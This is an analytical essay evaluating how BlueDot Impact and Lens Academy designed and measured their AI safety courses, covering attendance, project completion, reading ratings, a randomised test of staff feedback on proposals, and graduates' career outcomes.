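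Discussions helped participants catch some mistakes they might have missed on their own. Most of the participants Jones interviewed had used AI models to explain difficult readings. The explanations sometimes included made-up information, and participants only realised this during the session.

Projects are better evidence of whether people can use what they have learned. Participants had about 20 hours to produce something of their own, such as an explainer, an experiment or a policy analysis. For June, BlueDot advertised for judges and had applicants mark a sample project before hiring them. The judges scored each submission on a rubric that emphasised clear communication. But because participants chose their own topics, someone could write an excellent policy analysis after forgetting how RLHF works, so projects are weak evidence of what people learned in any one session.

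### Signs of a mismatch

A designer can look for mismatches by filling in a table like the one above for every session. If an objective has no evidence beside it, nobody will know whether participants met it. If a reading doesn't fit in any row, the designer should cut it or make it optional, even if participants love it.

High ratings can also hide how hard the readings are. The June session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest-rated resources on the course but also drew the most complaints, and several participants said the readings were very hard.

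Sometimes the readings address a narrower question than the session's. In another BlueDot course, the question for *Unit 2* is "What makes aligning AI difficult?", and the unit begins with three resources about RLHF and its variants. The unit includes an article on where RLHF fails, and studying such failures is one way to learn why alignment is hard. But participants who learned only how RLHF works would not be able to answer the unit's question.

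### Starting from a single book

Lens Academy built its six-week introductory course around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that if anyone built superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, it would kill everyone. In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant writes that they expected a single book to feel restrictive but found that it made the course more coherent. Each discussion built on earlier chapters, and everyone had the same text to refer to.

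After each reading, participants wrote down everything they could remember without looking back. Next they said what had confused them and which claims they doubted, and then they answered questions by explaining or evaluating the arguments. An AI tutor commented on their reasoning, and the course used rubrics to assess some of their work. Lens Academy therefore collected plenty of evidence of learning, even though it had organised the course around a book.

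Course designers have good reason to start from a strong text. An author who develops an argument over several hundred pages can show how each claim depends on the others, which is hard to do with a dozen articles by different people. A good book may also prompt questions that the designer would not have thought to write objectives for. Without such a text, teaching can become scattered, as BlueDot's is on the limits of RLHF.

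The drawback is that the course takes on the book's opinions and omissions. Participants could finish the course understanding one argument for AI takeover well but knowing little about what critics say or what other approaches to safety exist. Lens Academy's founder, commenting on the participant's post, said that the book was not perfect and that the course would probably add resources on the AI safety field and possible next steps. The founder added that Lens Academy's other courses still use dozens of separate resources. The participant's praise is limited evidence, since they already thought AI safety was important and did not compare what they learned with what a mixed reading list would have taught them.

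Using one book can still be consistent with backward design. If the objective is to reconstruct and criticise the argument that advanced AI could take over, a book that makes the full argument is an obvious choice. A single book would be a poor fit for BlueDot's alignment course, which introduced people to several competing approaches.

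## Whether the courses got better

BlueDot's alignment course kept more of its participants in 2024 than in 2023, and more of them finished a project. Between March and June 2024, the share who submitted a high-quality project almost doubled. But these figures don't measure how much people learned, and BlueDot changed so much else at the same time that backward design may have had little to do with the improvement.

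### The figures

Jones published the 2023 figures and most of the March figures in July 2024. The June figures and the quality ratings come from the retrospective Jones wrote that October.

| Measure | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last session of the learning phase | about 44% | 74% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Share of submitted projects rated high-quality | not given | 42% | 56% |
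| Share of participants with a high-quality project | not given | 15% | 28% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, 0.36 × 0.42 = 0.15 for March and 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.28 for June. If judges in June had rated only 42% of projects high-quality, as in March, June's figure would have been 0.50 × 0.42 = 0.21. So 6 points of the 13-percentage-point increase came from more people submitting, and the other 7 depend on the judges' ratings.

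The 2023 figures are the least reliable. In BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, staff say they weren't tracking attendance at the start of that year, so the 44% is an estimate. They also describe the 2023 project phase as "totally unstructured and not helpful". Those projects were closer to career planning than research, so the figures behind the rise from 17% to 36% are for two different tasks.

Jones gave two figures for attendance at the end of the March 2024 course's learning phase, 74% in July and 71% in October, and did not explain the difference. He may have corrected the data or changed how he counted participants. The October retrospective compares the 71% with attendance at session 8 of the June course. But the March course's learning phase ended with session 7, and only 54% of participants came to session 8, the first project session. Whichever figure is right, attendance fell in the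 June course, by either 4 or 7 points.

Jones attributed at least part of that drop to the extra week. But in March attendance fell only from 75% to 74% between sessions 6 and 7, and at that rate another week would have lowered it by about one point. The June iteration also ran through the summer, when more people are on holiday.

Jones compared the March results with completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses. This comparison favours BlueDot, because anyone can enrol in most online courses, whereas BlueDot screens its applicants and expects them at a weekly meeting. BlueDot's own pandemics course of October 2023 is a fairer comparison. In that course, 62% of participants attended the last learning session and 25% submitted a project. The March alignment course did better on both measures.

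### What ratings and attendance can show

BlueDot wanted graduates to have a positive impact on important problems, but Jones thought this would be slow and very difficult to measure. He relied instead on proxies that are easy to count and ought to rise as a course improves, including attendance, ratings of the readings, and the number and quality of projects.

Attendance can overstate or understate how much participants learn. Someone can attend every session and learn little. In March, some participants missed project sessions because they were meeting their facilitator one-to-one or working on their projects, and they were all counted as absent.

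Participants in the March iteration gave the core resources an average of 4.35 out of 5, across 6,118 ratings. Jones reports that 91% of those resources averaged more than 4. He gave no overall average for June, so it isn't clear whether ratings rose.

A high rating may only mean that someone enjoyed a reading. One March participant, who already knew quite a bit about neural networks, praised a video as a helpful refresher, which suggests they learned little new from it. People who drop out also stop rating the readings, so ratings for later sessions come from those who liked the course enough to stay.

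People are also poor judges of how much they have learned. In a 2019 experiment at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned physics students to a lecture or to a class where they worked on problems covering the same material. The students who worked on problems scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. A course designer who followed ratings alone might therefore cut the exercises that teach the most.

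BlueDot's best direct evidence of learning comes from interviews in which most June participants could explain roughly how RLHF works. Jones did not publish similar interviews from March, so the June interviews can't show whether people learned more in June than in March.

### Why more people finished projects

Jones designed both 2024 iterations, and BlueDot wrote learning objectives for each. Planning from objectives therefore can't by itself explain why the June iteration went better than the March one. It might explain some of the improvement over 2023, but the 2023 course had objectives too.

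The project phase changed much more. In March, BlueDot moved people into new cohorts with others working on similar topics. Attendance dropped by 20 percentage points in one week, and only 39% came to the last project session. Several facilitators told Jones the reshuffle was a mistake, and one said the new cohorts were much less engaged. In June, BlueDot kept people in their original cohorts, and far fewer left at that point.

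BlueDot also gave June participants more help with their projects:

- a template for the proposal and another for the write-up
- regular check-ins where they set goals
- clearer instructions for giving each other feedback
- examples of the best projects from March

Jones was unsure which of these changes had made the difference. The evidence is strongest for keeping cohorts together, because attendance in March had dropped just when BlueDot split them up.

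Backward design may deserve some credit for the sample projects, which show participants what good evidence of learning looks like before they start. Participants in March had asked for examples that BlueDot did not yet have. But BlueDot could have added samples and templates to any course, even one with no objectives.

The rise in quality may partly reflect a change of judges. BlueDot hired judges for the June iteration, having previously relied on its own staff, some of its facilitators and people it knew. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes a high-quality project as novel, well communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. These are matters of judgement, and the new judges may have been more generous. BlueDot could have checked by asking them to mark some of the March projects without telling them which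 iteration the projects came from.

BlueDot may also have admitted people who were more likely to do well. In March, 27% of PhD students submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. Jones planned to favour PhD students in the next round, look at applicants' writing, and be stricter about removing people who missed sessions. But admitting more PhD students can't explain the whole rise, because at March's rate even a course made up entirely of them would have reached only 27%, just below June's overall rate of 28%.

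BlueDot was also not very good at predicting which applicants would do well. In March, 14% of its highest-rated applicants submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

### The test of proposal feedback

BlueDot Impact ran a randomised test of whether staff comments on project proposals would improve the project phase. June participants submitted a proposal before starting their projects, and staff had time to comment on only about half of the proposals. BlueDot Impact reports that it chose these at random from those submitted before 29 August 2024. Staff commented on 41 proposals and did not comment on the other 40.

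The comments suggested ways to narrow each project and make it more original or useful. Judges scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on three criteria, with research quality counted twice in the total.

| Result | Staff feedback (41 proposals) | No staff feedback (40 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Project submitted | 78% | 85% |
| Rated high-quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
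| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and BlueDot concluded that it should stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. It suggested three possible reasons for the result. Participants already got comments from their cohort and facilitator. The staff comments dealt mostly with ideas, but beginners' projects often succeed or fail on execution. Early criticism may have discouraged people.

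The test was too small to detect a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on submissions runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 10. BlueDot had expected at least a small improvement, and this result doesn't rule one out, but it makes a large improvement unlikely. That is probably reason enough not to write comments on every proposal, since doing so takes a lot of staff time.

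The result is also a reason for caution about the other changes, because BlueDot Impact did not test the templates, the sample projects or the stable cohorts as it had tested feedback. Feedback had seemed sensible too, and some participants told BlueDot that without it they didn't know whether their project idea was good. If staff had commented on every proposal, they might easily have listed feedback among the reasons June went well.

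### What graduates did next

In May 2024, BlueDot Impact reported that the share of its 2022 alignment participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. BlueDot had offered places to 342 people and judged from their applications that 18 already worked in the field. In early 2024, staff searched for the same people online and sent them a survey. They found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, which is 36% of the 342, not the reported 37%.

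These people took the course two years before the 2024 redesigns, so their careers can't show whether the redesigns worked. At most, the figure is evidence for the 2022 curriculum, Ngo's reading list, which BlueDot describes as a static list of resources with a few open-ended discussion prompts.

Even for 2022, the figure is weak evidence of how far the course changed people's careers. Of the 105 people who had entered the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to do so. BlueDot believed that most of the other 20 (about 6% of those offered places) would not have entered it without the course. For the 85, it claimed only that the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, based on their own accounts. There were also more AI safety jobs to apply for by 2024.

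BlueDot Impact gave even less detail to support its later claims. In 2025 it wrote that about 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained (20%) were in high-impact jobs. It now advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't say which roles count or how it arrived at the figure. Both figures are lower than the 36% from 2022, but they cover different periods and probably different kinds of job, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the courses got worse.

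Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published results for a comparison group. She suggests comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. Programmes already have the application scores, and researchers could check public profiles to see who went on to work in AI safety.

Jones did something similar on a very small scale while reviewing the March 2024 applications. He looked up a few people BlueDot had rejected and found that they had since entered AI safety or seemed to be seriously trying to. He took this as a sign that BlueDot should have accepted them. But it also suggests that some of the graduates BlueDot counts as successes would have entered the field without the course.

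A comparison of borderline applicants would have limits too. Some readers of the audit replied that a few exceptional participants, who are rarely near the cut-off, account for most of a programme's impact. The comparison would also test the course as a whole, so BlueDot would have to make it both before and after a redesign to find out whether the redesign had helped.

### Governance and later courses

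The public evidence on the 2024 governance course is very thin. By late October 2024, BlueDot Impact's blog listed several reviews of the alignment course, but the only post labelled as governance was about advertising. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* lists dates for two 2024 iterations, a cost of about £600 per participant, and three endorsements, including one from an economist who now works on AI risk for the UK government. BlueDot chose which endorsements to print, so they don't show what usually happened to participants.

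The closest thing to a result is Jones's remark that keeping governance cohorts together seemed to help people continue into the project phase. He based this on an initial analysis and gave no figures.

BlueDot does not appear to have published results for the October 2024 alignment course either. Jones had planned to rewrite session 2 for it, so attendance, ratings and a few interviews from October would have been the best available evidence on whether this kind of revision helps.

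BlueDot Impact reported that 86% of ratings for its first bootcamp for operations staff were five stars and that nine participants said they would apply for AI safety roles. It named two better measures of success, which were how many participants got jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute and whether graduates were working in AI safety about three months later. The posts BlueDot Impact lists from April to November 2026 cover subjects such as facilitation, expenses and strategy, but none seems to review a course's results.

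BlueDot Impact could now run much larger tests than the one on proposals. It says it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total has since passed 10,000.

### Evidence from other classrooms

The limited research on backward design elsewhere does not give a reliable estimate of how much BlueDot should expect to gain from it. A fair test is hard to arrange because teachers who start planning backward often also add new exercises and assessments, which might have helped students under any planning method.

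The evidence is much better for active learning, in which students solve problems or discuss ideas instead of only listening. In 2014, Scott Freeman and colleagues combined 225 studies of undergraduate science, engineering and mathematics courses. Active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. Students in traditional lectures were also more likely to fail.

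Backward design may lead to more active learning, because a designer who wants participants to be able to criticise an argument will probably have them practise doing so. But BlueDot shouldn't expect a gain as large as the one Freeman and his colleagues found, because they compared active classes with lectures, and BlueDot's participants were already meeting in small discussion groups before the redesigns.

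BlueDot's participants also differ from undergraduates, who need to pass their exams and usually stay until the end of term. Most of the people BlueDot Impact interviewed were already very busy, and nothing forced them to finish the course. A more demanding exercise might teach more to those who stay but cause others to leave. Any test of a redesign should therefore include the participants who dropped out.

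When BlueDot rewrote session 2, it could have tested the change by randomly assigning half its cohorts to the old version and half to the new one. A few weeks later, it could have asked everyone to explain how a misaligned AI system might cause a catastrophe, and had someone mark the answers without knowing which version each person had taken. This would have measured learning directly, although it would have tested only one revised session rather than backward design as a whole.
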